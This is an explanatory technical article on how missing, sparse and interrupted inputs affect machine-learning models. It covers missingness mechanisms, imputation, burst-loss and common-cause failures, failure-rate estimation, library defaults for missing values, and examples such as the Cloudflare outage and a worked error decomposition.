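# Missing, sparse and interrupted input data: effects on machine-learning performance and risks in deployment

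## What missing, sparse and interrupted inputs are

A machine-learning model computes an output from inputs that its developers chose in advance. Once the model is in use, some of those inputs fail to arrive, and the system around it must still respond. A hospital model may have to estimate the risk of severe injury while the patient's blood sample is still in the laboratory. A driver-assistance system may lose a camera on a motorway when a connector comes loose. A wind farm's model may forecast the next six hours of output from four days of turbine readings, even though one sensor has been repeating the same number since yesterday.

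Such cases are common. *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) studied 678 patients who came to a trauma centre in Bordeaux after high-speed accidents, and 254 of them (37.5%) were missing a value for at least one of the four predictors in the models. Stuck sensors are also a common fault, but they affect few hours of data. *WeatherReal* (2024), a benchmark of weather-station observations, lists recording one value over a long period as a common station error. *Vernier* (2026), which learns surface weather from some 59,500 stations, masks every run of 24 or more identical nonzero hourly values, which removes at most 0.15% of the hours of any variable. A sensor stuck for 20 hours would pass this check, so the true share is somewhat higher, but it is plainly small. A forecast's average error over all hours will therefore hardly reflect its performance during a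 fault.

### Forms of absence

A missing input is a value or a whole stream that the model expects but has not received when it must produce an output. A sparse input arrives at fewer points in time or space than the designers planned for, such as a temperature every three hours instead of every hour, or from ten stations instead of forty. An interrupted input is a stream with gaps, which are continuous periods without fresh data. These categories overlap, because a model that expects hourly values but receives one every three hours is missing two values in three. An investigator has to record the spacing of a sparse input and the start and length of each gap.

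A stream can fall silent in two ways. In a blackout the content disappears, and in a freeze the last content keeps repeating. Suh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blackout vs. Freeze*, tested robot controllers under both. They produced a blackout by replacing each image with an all-black frame, and a freeze by supplying over and over the frame from the moment the fault began. A worker's hand over the lens has the first effect, and a communication failure can have the second. For single numbers, *Tureis* (2026), on sensor faults in smart homes, defines the stuck reading as

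x̃[k] = s for τ ≤ k < τ + Δ, and x̃[k] = x[k] otherwise,

where x[k] is the original reading at step k, τ the step at which the fault begins, Δ its duration and s the stuck value. Since s may lie well inside the normal range, a check for impossible values will let it through.

Software can also make missing data look like a stuck sensor. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) simulates the two as separate faults, but in both cases the forecaster receives the last value repeated, because the benchmark fills missing readings by carrying the previous one forward. The faults differ in extent. Stuck readings affect up to half of the continuous channels, each in its own window, whereas missing data affects every channel at once for up to about half of the input history. A reader therefore can't tell from the word "missing" in a fault log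 what input the model received.

Faults that occur together often have a single cause. Windmann and colleagues cite a buoy on which low battery voltage affected every temperature sensor of one type. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and a sensor can't serve as a backup for its neighbour when the failure affects both.

The stage at which data are missing also matters. A developer who finds missing values in the training records can drop the incomplete records, or fill in the values using everything else in the file, including the patient's outcome. A doctor whose patient lacks a test result cannot drop the patient or use an outcome that is not yet known. Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods across the Stages of Producing Clinical Prediction Models*, observe that developers have traditionally handled missing data without considering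 whether the finished model may have to run with missing inputs. Validation, which comes between development and use, estimates how well the model will perform. If validation handles missing inputs in a way that the hospital cannot reproduce, the estimate will not apply to the model as the hospital uses it.

### Why an input is absent

The missingness mechanism is the process that determines which inputs are absent, together with the factors that process depends on. The standard classification of these mechanisms goes back to Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976). Before then, according to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018), analysts usually assumed that values went missing entirely by chance.

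*Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, from Stef van Buuren's textbook, explains three classes of missing data with a weighing scale. If the battery runs out, the scale loses readings regardless of what is on it, and the data are missing completely at random (MCAR). If the scale fails more often on a soft surface than on a hard one, and someone recorded the surface each time, the data are missing at random (MAR), because failures are random among weighings on the same surface. If the scale fails more often under heavy objects, whether a reading is missing depends on the weight itself, and the data are missing not at random (MNAR).

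Let X be all the inputs, X_obs the inputs that arrived, and M the observation pattern, the record of which inputs are present or absent in one case. MCAR means P(M | X) = P(M). MAR means P(M | X) = P(M | X_obs). MNAR means neither equation holds.

The name MAR has caused confusion because "random" applies only after taking the observed data into account, which is not how most people understand the word. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, found that Rubin's paper did not mention MCAR and that authors use MAR in two senses. Rubin required the condition to hold only for the missingness pattern that occurred in the data at hand, while most later authors require it for every pattern that could occur. The stricter definition is the relevant one for a deployed system, which may encounter patterns that have not yet occurred in its data.

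The same amount of missing data can arise through different mechanisms. *Communication-constrained multiagent risk estimation* (2026), a simulation of adults with sore throats, hides about 30% of the entries in nine fields under each of three mechanisms. Under MCAR, the hiding ignores all values. Under MAR, it depends on age, duration of illness and cough, which are never hidden. Under MNAR, positive findings are more likely to be hidden. A test report that gives only "30% missing" could describe any of the three. The incomplete data cannot show whether a mechanism is MAR or MNAR, because the values needed to distinguish them are missing. Distinguishing them requires knowledge of the equipment and of the people who order the tests.

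### From estimating parameters to predicting

Rubin was concerned with estimating parameters, such as how much each year of age raises the odds of death. For likelihood-based inference, an analyst may ignore the missingness mechanism if the data are MAR and the mechanism's parameters are distinct from those under study. Many textbooks give advice based on this result, and developers of predictive models have borrowed that advice. But prediction aims instead to give a good answer for the next case from whatever inputs that case has.

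Advice on handling missing data differs between estimating parameters and making predictions, as imputation and deletion show. Imputation means filling an absent value with an estimate before the model runs, such as the average, the last reading, or a guess from the other inputs. Multiple imputation draws several plausible values instead of one, and for estimating parameters it must use the outcome to draw them. Tsvetanova and colleagues note that the outcome is unknown at the moment of prediction. Catoire and colleagues point out that deleting incomplete records is safe for estimating parameters only when data are missing completely at random (MCAR). Yet given enough data, a well-specified model built this way can predict properly for patients with complete records under any missingness mechanism, because it learned from similar patients. This approach does not help with patients whose records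 are incomplete.

A value filled in for estimation should be an unbiased guess at the truth, but *Missing Data Imputation for Prediction* argues that one filled in for prediction should be as conspicuous as possible, so that the model can detect the absence. A missingness indicator does this more directly, by adding an extra input that is 1 when a given value is absent and 0 when it is present.

Recognising that a value is missing can help a model because the absence may itself carry information about the outcome, which is called informative missingness. In the Bordeaux data, 48 of the 121 patients without an oxygen entry (40%) had severe injuries, compared with 99 of the 557 patients with one (18%). Catoire and colleagues had suggested that staff might skip the measurement in patients who looked well, which would make severe injuries less common among patients without the entry, so the direction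 of such an effect cannot be assumed. The best attainable prediction may depend on which values were recorded as well as on the values themselves.

This help lasts only as long as the habits behind it. Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, worked with a healthcare provider whose records marked 40.5% of 121,329 adults as vaccinated against COVID-19, although public data put the region's figure between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many people had been vaccinated elsewhere, and the provider had not been told. If it added a question to its intake form, the recorded rate would rise suddenly while the patients' health stayed the same. Such a change in the missingness mechanism between development and use is called a missingness shift. "Not vaccinated" and "not recorded" also look identical in the vaccination field, so no one can construct a missingness indicator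 afterwards. Automation can also cause a shift. *Rethinking GNNs and Missing Features* (2026) considers training data whose gaps depend on the values, followed by automatically collected data with no gaps or purely random ones.

### Measures of performance

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual values. If a forecaster predicts 10, 12 and 9 megawatts for a wind farm that delivers 11, 12 and 12, the errors are 1, 0 and 3, and the MSE is (1 + 0 + 9)/3, or about 3.3. The last error accounts for nine-tenths of the MSE. On data from a single wind turbine, Windmann and colleagues measured an MSE of 0.389 (in standardised units) for a forecaster that repeats the last reading, and 0.514 for the same forecaster under the worst of eight simulated faults. The degradation ratio, which is the error with the fault divided by the error without it,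 is 1.32. A low error on intact data doesn't guarantee a low error under faults. In *TS-Fault* (2026), another forecasting benchmark, the model with the second-lowest error on intact data had the highest error under faults.

For yes-or-no outcomes, many studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing and 1 is perfect. If two sick patients score 0.9 and 0.4 and two healthy patients score 0.5 and 0.1, three of the four sick–healthy pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. Halving every score would not change the AUROC, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

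The AUROC does not measure calibration. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) defines a model as well calibrated if events to which it assigns probability p happen with frequency p. Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 should fall ill. Suppose a laboratory outage removes everyone's blood test and the software fills in a healthy value, so that the predicted risk for these patients drops to 10%, half the real risk. The AUROC may barely change, because the model may still rank patients in largely the same order.

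The Brier score is the mean squared error of predicted probabilities against outcomes coded 0 or 1. It reflects both ordering and calibration, but interpreting it requires a baseline. In Bordeaux, 21.7% of patients had severe injuries, so assigning every patient a probability of 21.7% would score 0.217 × 0.783, or 0.170. Catoire and colleagues report overall scores of 0.165, 0.228 and 0.299 for three ways of handling absent predictors. Lower scores are better, so the second and third did worse than assigning every patient the same probability.

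The usual measure for robots is the task success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes the task. In trials by Suh and colleagues, a real robot put a block in a bowl in 10 of 10 attempts with working cameras, 9 of 10 when the camera overlooking the scene showed only black, and 5 of 10 when that camera's image froze. These rates are imprecise because each comes from only 10 attempts. A 95% confidence interval around 9 of 10 runs from roughly 60% to 98%.

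### When a loss of accuracy matters

None of these measures accounts for harm. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a car braking for no reason. Automotive safety engineers rate a hazard by its severity (how bad the injuries could be), exposure (how often the system is in a situation where the hazard could injure someone) and controllability (how likely it is that the driver or others can still prevent the harm). A hazardous event is a failure that happens in a situation where the hazard could injure someone.

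A reversing camera that goes black in a parked car causes no harm. The same fault is a hazardous event of high severity if the car is backing out of a drive where children play. Exposure may be only a few seconds per trip, and a driver who sees a black screen can stop. If the image freezes instead, controllability is much lower, because the screen still shows an empty drive and the driver may not notice the fault.

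The robot trials show that a fault's effect on task success can differ greatly from its effect on safety. In simulation, a black wrist camera cut the success rate of one controller, π0.5, from 95.3% to 21.3%, but the robot touched things other than its target in only 1.4% of time steps, compared with 2.0% when the camera worked. It knocked other objects aside in 5.3% of episodes, up from 2.0%, so the fault was not harmless, but its main effect was to make the robot fail at its task. On the real robot, a black scene camera led to only one fewer success in ten attempts. In two of the nine successful attempts, however, the robot touched something other than the target, which never happened with working cameras. If it touched a person's hand, this fault would be more dangerous than the wrist-camera fault, despite its smaller effect on success.

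An assessment therefore has to keep accuracy and consequences separate until the last step. The assessor starts by recording which inputs fail, how often and for how long, so that later tests can imitate real faults. The assessor then predicts what the model will return when each input is absent, and measures the loss of accuracy by removing inputs and comparing errors. The next step is to repair the model by making it tolerate gaps, and then to measure the loss again. Because no repair covers every fault, the system also needs to detect gaps during operation and have a fallback that replaces its normal output when inputs are inadequate. Finally, the assessor can combine the remaining loss with severity, exposure and controllability to estimate the risk, which nobody can judge acceptable or not before this step.

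## Finding out which inputs fail, how often and for how long

The faults in a published benchmark may not resemble those of a particular system. Windmann and colleagues chose the fault severities in their forecasting benchmark to make results comparable across datasets, and did not estimate them from faults in the field. They leave it to users to calibrate the benchmark to a specific system's recorded faults, so an organisation without such records would first have to start recording faults.

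### Building the inventory

An inventory has one entry for every input the model takes. The entry lists the source, which may be a sensor, a laboratory or a person filling in a form, and each step between the source and the model. It also gives the rate at which values should arrive and the age beyond which a value is useless. For each way the input can fail, the assessor adds how often that happens, how long it can last, as a range, and which other inputs tend to fail at the same time.

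A value may pass through several systems before it reaches a model. *Deployment and validation of the CLL treatment infection model* (Agius, Riis-Jensen and colleagues, 2024) describes a Danish model that predicts whether patients newly diagnosed with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia will have a serious infection or need treatment within two years. When staff enter a value, the record system stores it in one database. A nightly job copies it to a second database and from there to a third, and a script translates names and units before the model runs. Any of these steps can lose a value, and a result entered in the morning can't reach the model before night.

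The team checked the data path by running the model twice on the same patients, first with data from the research database and then with data from the live hospital system. They compared the predicted risk, the model's confidence and how much each feature contributed to the prediction. Where a contribution differed, they searched the raw data for a mismatched name or unit, corrected the translation and reran the model on every patient until the outputs agreed.

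The expected rate belongs in the inventory because without it a slow sensor looks like a broken one. Goodman, Nzoyem and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Multivariate Imputation Models on Wearable Device Data*, put nine signals from one smartwatch on a one-minute grid. The watch updates one of them, an energy score, only every three minutes, so two readings in three would have looked missing if the researchers had not carried each score forward. Their counts for one wearer, a person with epilepsy, come close to a finished inventory:

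| Signal | Sensor | Gaps | Median length | 90th percentile | Longest | What is missing with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | optical | 162 | 25 min | 155 min | 24.9 h | time between beats, always; stress score, 99% of the time |
| Blood oxygen | optical | 12,928 | 1 min | 3 min | 73.2 h | heart rate, 30% of the time |
| Step count | motion | 37 | 56 min | 212 min | 3.9 h | nearly every other signal |

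Blood oxygen had 80 times as many gaps as heart rate, but most of them lasted a minute. For every signal, the longest quarter of the gaps accounted for between 61% and 89% of the missing time. A mean duration would not show this, so the inventory needs the median, a high percentile and the longest gap. The numbers would be different for a wearer with other habits.

### What causes gaps

Hardware is the obvious cause of missing inputs, because sensors wear out, batteries run flat and connectors work loose. In *The Missing Input Problem*, Laftchiev, Yan and Nikovski (2020) attribute many missing readings in networks of connected devices to the frequent use of consumer-grade sensors.

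Readings from a working sensor can still get lost in transmission. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effects of Network Quality of Service* (2026), a study of remote surgery, interference on hospital Wi-Fi causes errors in bursts. Mobile networks can lose packets for hundreds of milliseconds when the signal fades, the network is congested or a device moves between cells.

Whether a delayed record counts as missing depends on the deadline. Alvarez-Merino, Ramirez-Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Multi-Connectivity Strategies for Reliable Low-Latency Uplink Communications*, drove a car around Aalborg in Denmark while it sent data over two mobile networks at once. They treated a packet as useful only if it arrived within 800 milliseconds, since a person steering a vehicle remotely can't use an older one. In the worst rural run, one network missed that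 deadline for 46.2% of packets. A third of those packets arrived within ten seconds, so a system that bills customers monthly would have counted them as received.

Many inputs are missing because of a person's decision. A hospital model often lacks a test result because nobody ordered the test, and *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data* points out that how often staff measure a value depends on how abnormal they expect it to be. The cause can also lie outside the clinic. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* warns against reading a missing cholesterol test in this group as a sign of low risk, since it may reflect fragmented care. Wearers' decisions can also interrupt sensor data. In *Towards Objective Estimation of Physical Functioning Status in Breast-Cancer Patients* (2026), patients took the watch off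 to charge it or because it was uncomfortable, switched off Bluetooth, or never granted the app the permissions it needed.

Software upstream of the model can remove an input even when the sensor is working. *LSM-2* (Xu, Narayanswamy and colleagues, 2025), which presents a model for wearable data, lists three kinds of gap: the wearer has taken the device off, one of its sensors is off, or a filter has removed readings that look impossible. If an engineer tightens the filter, there will be more gaps. If a laboratory renames a test, a translation script that doesn't recognise the new name will drop the result for every patient from that day on. Such a failure starts abruptly and is unrelated to anyone's health, so plotting the percentage of values missing from each input every day will usually reveal it.

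Some interruptions are deliberate. Devices switch sensors off to save power, and people interfere with satellite navigation. *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association IATA, distinguishes jamming, which drowns out the satellite signals and leaves the aircraft without a position, from spoofing, which replaces the signals with false ones. A log of gaps will miss spoofing because the aircraft still receives a position, though a false one, sometimes with no warning in the cockpit. IATA names military forces as the most significant source of deliberate interference. Solar storms and faulty television transmitters can also block the signals.

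### Measured rates

In hospitals, the share of missing values can differ greatly between the data used to develop a model and the live data it receives. Agius and colleagues compared the research data behind their leukaemia model, from 3,720 patients diagnosed before 2018, with live records of patients diagnosed from 2018 onwards at two hospitals. The clinical stage of the disease was missing for none of the research patients but for 72% of those in the live records. The missing share rose from 21% to 91% for an important genetic marker and from 0.4% to 100% for a score of general fitness. Most of these values were in the live system, but in parts of the record that the model could not read, whereas researchers had typed them into structured fields for the research database. Laboratory tests showed the opposite pattern, with twice as much missing in the research data, so no single correction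 factor could have converted the research rates into live ones.

How often an input is missing also depends on when the model makes its prediction. *Serial 12-Lead Electrocardiogram–Based Deep-Learning Model for Hospital Admission Prediction* covers 30,421 emergency patients with heart complaints. When the model made its prediction, six of the nine laboratory values were missing for more than 90% of these patients, and creatinine, a marker of kidney function, was missing for 60%. Creatinine was missing for only 10% of the 11,273 patients who had at least two electrocardiograms, for whom more time had passed before the prediction.

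Xu and colleagues collected minute-by-minute readings from the wearables of 60,440 people between March and May 2024. None of their 1.6 million day-long records was complete, and on average 49% of a record was missing. That average excludes days with more than 80% missing, so the average across all days is higher.

According to *Smart meters in Great Britain, quarterly update June 2026* (2026), 3.1 million of 40 million smart meters, or about 8%, were not communicating with the energy supplier. Ofgem, the energy regulator, lists the share that was communicating on the same date by supplier in *Smart meter performance*. It was 91.7% for British Gas and 98.1% for a smaller supplier called E. These figures are snapshots, so they would look the same whether 8% of meters had failed permanently or every meter was offline 8% of the time. A model that forecasts demand would need a different remedy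 in each case. The actual pattern is probably somewhere between the two, since POST, the UK Parliament's science office, cites a 2023 committee finding that about half of the faulty meters had temporary problems.

IATA counted about 1.5 million GPS signal losses in 30.7 million flights between August 2021 and December 2025, using aircraft recordings from more than 300 operators. The yearly rate rose from 28 to 57 per 1,000 flights, and recovery took longer than 30 minutes in a significant number of cases. The worldwide rate is a poor guide to any one route. GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming* cites a report by Sweden and five neighbouring countries that more than 27% of flights in their region experienced interference in April 2025, and over 40% in some areas.

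Wireless links vary just as much by place. In the Danish measurements, the network that missed the 800-millisecond deadline for 46.2% of packets in the countryside missed it for only 0.1% in the city and 0.2% in the suburbs, at the same data rate. One drive is also not enough to establish the rate for a route. When the team repeated the rural loop on another day, the network missed the deadline for 8.8% of packets.

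There seem to be no public rates for several important faults, including a car's camera going black or freezing (per hour of driving), a robot losing a sensor in the middle of a task, and a software update removing an input from a deployed model. Manufacturers may have these numbers in warranty claims and fleet logs. An outside assessor has to ask for them or measure them, and shouldn't substitute a benchmark's default settings.

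### Why an average loss rate is not enough

Suppose a sensor sends ten readings a second and the system loses 5% of them. If the losses are independent, the model will often miss a single reading but almost never many in a row. The probability of losing any given ten consecutive readings is 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. At 36,000 readings an hour, a gap of a full second would begin about once in 34,000 years.

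Real losses tend to cluster, and the usual way to describe this is the Gilbert–Elliott model, which lets the link switch between a good state and a bad one. In its simplest form every reading gets through in the good state and none in the bad state. At each step, the link goes from good to bad with probability p and from bad to good with probability r. The average loss rate L and the mean burst length B are then

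L = p / (p + r) and B = 1 / r.

Rearranging the formulas gives the values needed to imitate a measured stream, r = 1/B and p = Lr/(1 − L). Both can also be calculated directly from a log, where r is the number of bursts divided by the number of lost readings and p is the number of bursts divided by the number of received readings.

Suppose the same stream loses the same 5%, but in bursts that average 20 readings, so that r = 0.05 and p ≈ 0.0026. In an hour it loses 1,800 readings in 90 bursts. After each lost reading the burst continues with probability 0.95, so it reaches ten readings with probability 0.95⁹, or 0.63. About 57 gaps an hour therefore last a second or more, and about seven last at least five seconds. A car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres in one second. A supplier could truthfully report "5% loss" for either pattern.

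A test can simulate the wrong pattern of data loss without anyone noticing. *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* (2026) describes a network emulator that treated the configured loss rate as p, the probability that a burst of losses starts at a given packet. With p at 1% and r, the probability that a burst ends, at 35%, this implied an average loss of 2.78%. Earlier versions of the setup supplied only one of the two parameters, so the losses were independent in a profile meant to imitate bursts at the edge of a mobile cell.

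*Robust Remote Reinforcement Learning over Unreliable Communication Channels using Homomorphic State Encoding* (Talli, Mason and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant of the model in which some messages fail in the good state and some survive in the bad one. Independent loss is the special case in which both states lose the same share of messages. In all these versions, the length of a bad period follows a geometric distribution, which makes very long gaps extremely rare. The smartwatch data don't fit this. The median heart-rate gap was 25 minutes and the 90th percentile was 155 minutes. A geometric distribution with the same median would put the 90th percentile at 83 minutes and make the 25-hour gap practically impossible. To allow for long bursts, the remote-surgery study uses a heavy-tailed distribution for their lengths. Where a log exists, replaying its actual gaps avoids having to choose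 a distribution.

### When the backup fails too

The usual protection against a lost input is a second source. If each of two sensors fails in a given hour with probability 1%, and the failures are independent, both fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. But if one in ten of each sensor's failures comes from a shared cause, such as a common power supply, that cause disables both with probability 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000. The total probability of losing both is then about eleven times the independent estimate. A third sensor on the same supply would hardly help, because the shared cause would still disable all three with probability 1 in 1,000.

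Related inputs can fail together, which can mislead a developer who plans to use one to replace another. On a smartwatch, heart rate and the time between beats are almost perfectly related, so a model can reconstruct one from the other with very little error, as Goodman and colleagues confirmed on minutes when all the signals were present. But both come from the same optical sensor, and whenever heart rate was missing, the time between beats was missing too. In aircraft, one lost satellite signal can degrade the position display, the terrain warning, the collision-avoidance system and the data link to controllers. A second GPS receiver on the same aircraft would lose the same signal, so IATA's recovery measures rely on ground beacons, inertial sensors and air traffic control. Repeated messages can also be lost together. In *AgentComm-Bench* (2026), sending messages redundantly helped robots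 less when losses came in bursts, because both copies tended to fall in the same burst.

Inputs that share equipment don't always fail together, so the inventory should record how often they do. The two Danish networks often had their rural antennas on the same towers. On the later rural drive, at the highest data rate, they missed the 800-millisecond deadline for 2.8% and 8.8% of packets. If these failures were independent, both networks would have missed it for 0.25% of packets, but Alvarez-Merino and colleagues measured 0.004%. Milder delays, above 150 milliseconds, coincided slightly more often than chance would predict (1.6% against 1.3%). Using both networks protected well against lost packets on that road, which a map of the towers could not have shown.

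### Estimating a rate from few failures

Often the log contains no failures of the kind that matters, but the rate may still be above zero. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). This falls to 5% when λT is about 3, so 3/T is a 95% upper bound on the rate, known as the rule of three. If fifty robots each work 200 hours without losing a camera, the upper bound is 3 failures per 10,000 hours. If failures did occur, the numerator rises to 4.7 for one failure, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. Showing that a fault happens less than once in a million hours takes three million hours without one, or 15 years for fifty robots that each work 4,000 hours a year.

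Counting readings instead of events can easily give far too low an upper bound on the failure rate. In four of the five later rural drives in Denmark, the two networks never failed together. Those drives involved roughly 310,000 packets, and treating every packet as an independent trial would give an upper bound of 1 joint loss in 100,000 packets. But losses cluster, so it is sounder to measure exposure in time. The four drives lasted about 16 minutes each, or 64 minutes in total, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 2.8 joint outages an hour, which is nowhere near good enough for a remotely driven vehicle.

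The bound also assumes that the log records every failure. If it records only half, the bound doubles. Logs can miss far more than half. *GPS Signal Interference Summary Report* (Faqir, 2025) cites IATA data for January 2023 to September 2024, in which incident reports contained 0.77 GPS interference events per 1,000 flights and aircraft recordings contained 79.85 signal losses per 1,000. The two sources cover different sets of flights and count slightly different things, so under-reporting does not explain all of the hundredfold difference. The recorded figure is also well above the 40 and 56 per 1,000 that IATA's later assessment gives for 2023 and 2024, presumably because the definitions or the flights differ. An assessor who quotes a failure rate should state who or what counted the failures.

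Finally, failure rates change. Latvia recorded 26 cases of GPS interference in its airspace in 2022, according to bb.lv's *GPS Interference in Latvia Decreases, but the Problem Remains Significant* (2026). The 95% upper bound from that count would have been 36 a year, but the country recorded 342 cases in 2023, 820 in 2024 and 1,276 in 2025. Such a bound does not hold if the cause changes, so the counting has to continue for as long as the system is in use. *Boeing's Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI* (Thomas, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor on the company's aircraft that automatically logs each symptom of interference and the aircraft's position at the time, and sends the data back to Boeing.

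## Working out what a model returns when an input is absent

When a blood test has not come back, the hospital's database holds an empty field. Most models can compute only with numbers, so some program between the database and the model must either stop with an error or fill in a value. That value affects the prediction, and often nobody on the project chose it. An assessor who has an inventory of failing inputs therefore has to find out what replaces each one.

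### Following the empty value through the software

Zero is a common filler for missing values, and its effect depends on the scale. Developers often standardise inputs by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which makes zero the average value. On the original scale, zero may be a body temperature of 0 °C. *Missing and Unseen Levels Handling*, a documentation page for the company H2O's product Driverless AI, states that the product's linear model fills gaps with the mean, while its neural network by default uses −5, which is five standard deviations below the mean after standardisation. A network trained with this filler can learn that −5 marks a missing value, but a network trained without it would process −5 as an extreme reading.

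The meaning of a missing-value code can also be lost when data moves between programs. XGBoost, a widely used library for building decision trees, treats a value as missing only if it equals the library's "missing" setting, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The default is NaN ("not a number"), the standard marker for an empty numeric field. If a laboratory writes −999 for a test it did not run and nobody changes the setting, XGBoost will treat −999 as a measurement. Conversely, a real zero can be treated as missing. Some storage formats leave out zeros to save space, and the method in *XGBoost* (2016), the paper that describes the library's algorithm, treats absent entries as missing. A patient with no previous admissions may then look the same as a patient whose history is unknown.

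XGBoost needs no filler for values it recognises as missing. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of questions, such as whether blood oxygen is below 94%, and each question has a default direction for cases without an answer. The training program picks the direction that fits the data better. Suppose 100 accident patients reach the oxygen question. Of the 40 with low oxygen, 20 are severely injured; of the 40 with normal oxygen, 4 are; and of the 20 with no reading, 8 are. If the patients without a reading join the low-oxygen group, 28 of 60 patients in that group are severely injured and 4 of 40 in the other, for a total squared error of 18.5. If they join the normal group, the counts are 20 of 40 with low oxygen and 12 of 60 in the normal group, and the error is 19.6. The tree therefore sends patients without a reading to the low-oxygen side, where the predicted risk is 47% (28 of 60),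 even if a patient is healthy and the sensor has just come loose. XGBoost itself uses a related measure of error and adds up the outputs of many trees.

Neural networks can instead learn a substitute for an absent input. *Imputation for Prediction* (Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2024) describes how a network called SAINT does this. SAINT turns each numeric input into an embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the network works with. When an input is absent, SAINT uses a "missing" embedding that it learned for that input in training. If the input was never absent in training, the network never learned that embedding, so its values are more or less arbitrary.

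Libraries differ most when a gap appears in an input that was always present during training:

- In scikit-learn's boosted trees, the case goes to whichever branch received more training cases. H2O's boosted trees do the same, according to *Missing Values*, another page of its documentation.
- CatBoost's *Missing values processing* gives a default that ranks a missing value below every real one. A stricter mode raises an error.
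- In LightGBM, as a user reported in 2021 in *missing values during prediction should throw an Exception*, a missing number became zero without any warning, so the model would still return a prediction if every input was missing.

A single library can handle missing values in more than one way. XGBoost's linear version treats them as zeros, while its trees learn which branch to send them down. Documentation gives only the defaults, which a project may have changed, so the assessor should also test the system by taking a real case, deleting one value at its source, and recording what each program passes on, through to the final output. It helps to then repeat the test with a range of ordinary values in place of the missing one. If the output without a haemoglobin test equals the output for a haemoglobin of 14, the system in effect assumes a healthy result for every untested patient.

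### A default score at Cloudflare

Tracing the effect of a missing input has to continue past the model, because other programs act on the model's output. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, uses a machine-learning model to help score each request from 1 (almost certainly automated) to 99 (almost certainly human). Website owners write rules that block requests with low scores.

Cloudflare (2025) described its outage of 18 November 2025. A change to database permissions caused a query to return duplicate rows, which went into the file listing the model's input features. The model normally used about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed the file past the software's limit of 200. The software crashed on the company's newer proxy (the program that passes requests along), and visitors got error pages. The older proxy kept running but gave every request a score of zero.

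According to Cloudflare's *Bot scores*, a score of zero means "not computed" and does not indicate that a request is safe or human, but a rule that only compares numbers treats it as a low score. Two months before the outage, Cloudflare's *Challenge bad bots* suggested that customers block any request that scored below 30 and did not come from a known good bot. Because zero is below 30, this rule would have blocked every human visitor on the older proxy. Cloudflare confirms that customers with bot-blocking rules would have seen large numbers of false positives, while customers whose rules did not use the score noticed nothing.

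The missing input in this case was the score that the customers' rules relied on. The 2026 version of *Challenge bad bots* also suggests narrower rules, which block a score of exactly 1 and require a further check for scores from 2 to 29. Neither rule applies to a score of zero, so they would have let in everyone, including bots. The outcome depended on how the inequality was written, and a customer who wrote "below 30" was probably thinking about bots rather than outages.

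The same outage also made Cloudflare's email filter less accurate at detecting spam, because the filter temporarily lost a source of data on the reputation of senders' addresses. The filter kept processing mail, and Cloudflare saw no critical effect on customers. An assessor should still look for this kind of fault in particular, because the output looks normal.

### Lost information and bad handling

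An absent input can raise the error for two reasons. The information it carried is gone, and the system may also make poor use of what remains. A small example separates the two. Let

Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise,

where X₁ and X₂ are standardised, normally distributed inputs with a correlation of 0.8, and the noise has a variance of 0.1. A model that knows this formula and receives both inputs predicts X₁ + X₂. Its mean squared error is 0.10, all of it noise.

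Now X₂ is missing, for reasons unrelated to any of the values. Because the inputs are correlated, X₂ can still be estimated from X₁, and its expected value is 0.8X₁. The best prediction is therefore X₁ + 0.8X₁, or 1.8X₁. The remaining variance in X₂ is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, which brings the error to 0.46. In *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?*, Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021) show that for linear functions like this one, filling in the expected value always gives the best possible prediction.

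If the software puts in zero instead, the model returns X₁ alone, and the error is the full variance of X₂ plus the noise, or 1.10. When X₁ is 1.5, for example, the model returns 1.5, while the best prediction is 2.7. Of the total increase in error of 1.00, 0.36 comes from losing the information in X₂ and 0.64 from filling in zero rather than the best estimate of X₂. With a correlation of ρ, these shares would be 1 − ρ² and ρ². Filling in zero therefore adds no avoidable error when the inputs are uncorrelated, and the avoidable error grows as the correlation gets stronger.

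Many systems hold the last value of X₂ instead. A stuck sensor or a frozen camera has the same effect without anyone having chosen it. If r is the correlation between the old value and the current one, the error is

2(1 − r) + 0.10,

because the difference between two standardised values with correlation r has a variance of 2(1 − r). Holding beats zero only while r exceeds 0.5. It beats the estimate from X₁ only while r exceeds 0.82.

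| What the model receives as X₂ | Error | Degradation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The current value | 0.10 | 1 |
| Last value, r = 0.9 | 0.30 | 3 |
| Expected value given X₁ | 0.46 | 4.6 |
| Zero | 1.10 | 11 |
| Last value, r = 0.5 | 1.10 | 11 |
| Last value, r = 0 | 2.10 | 21 |
| The code −5, never used in training | 26.10 | 261 |

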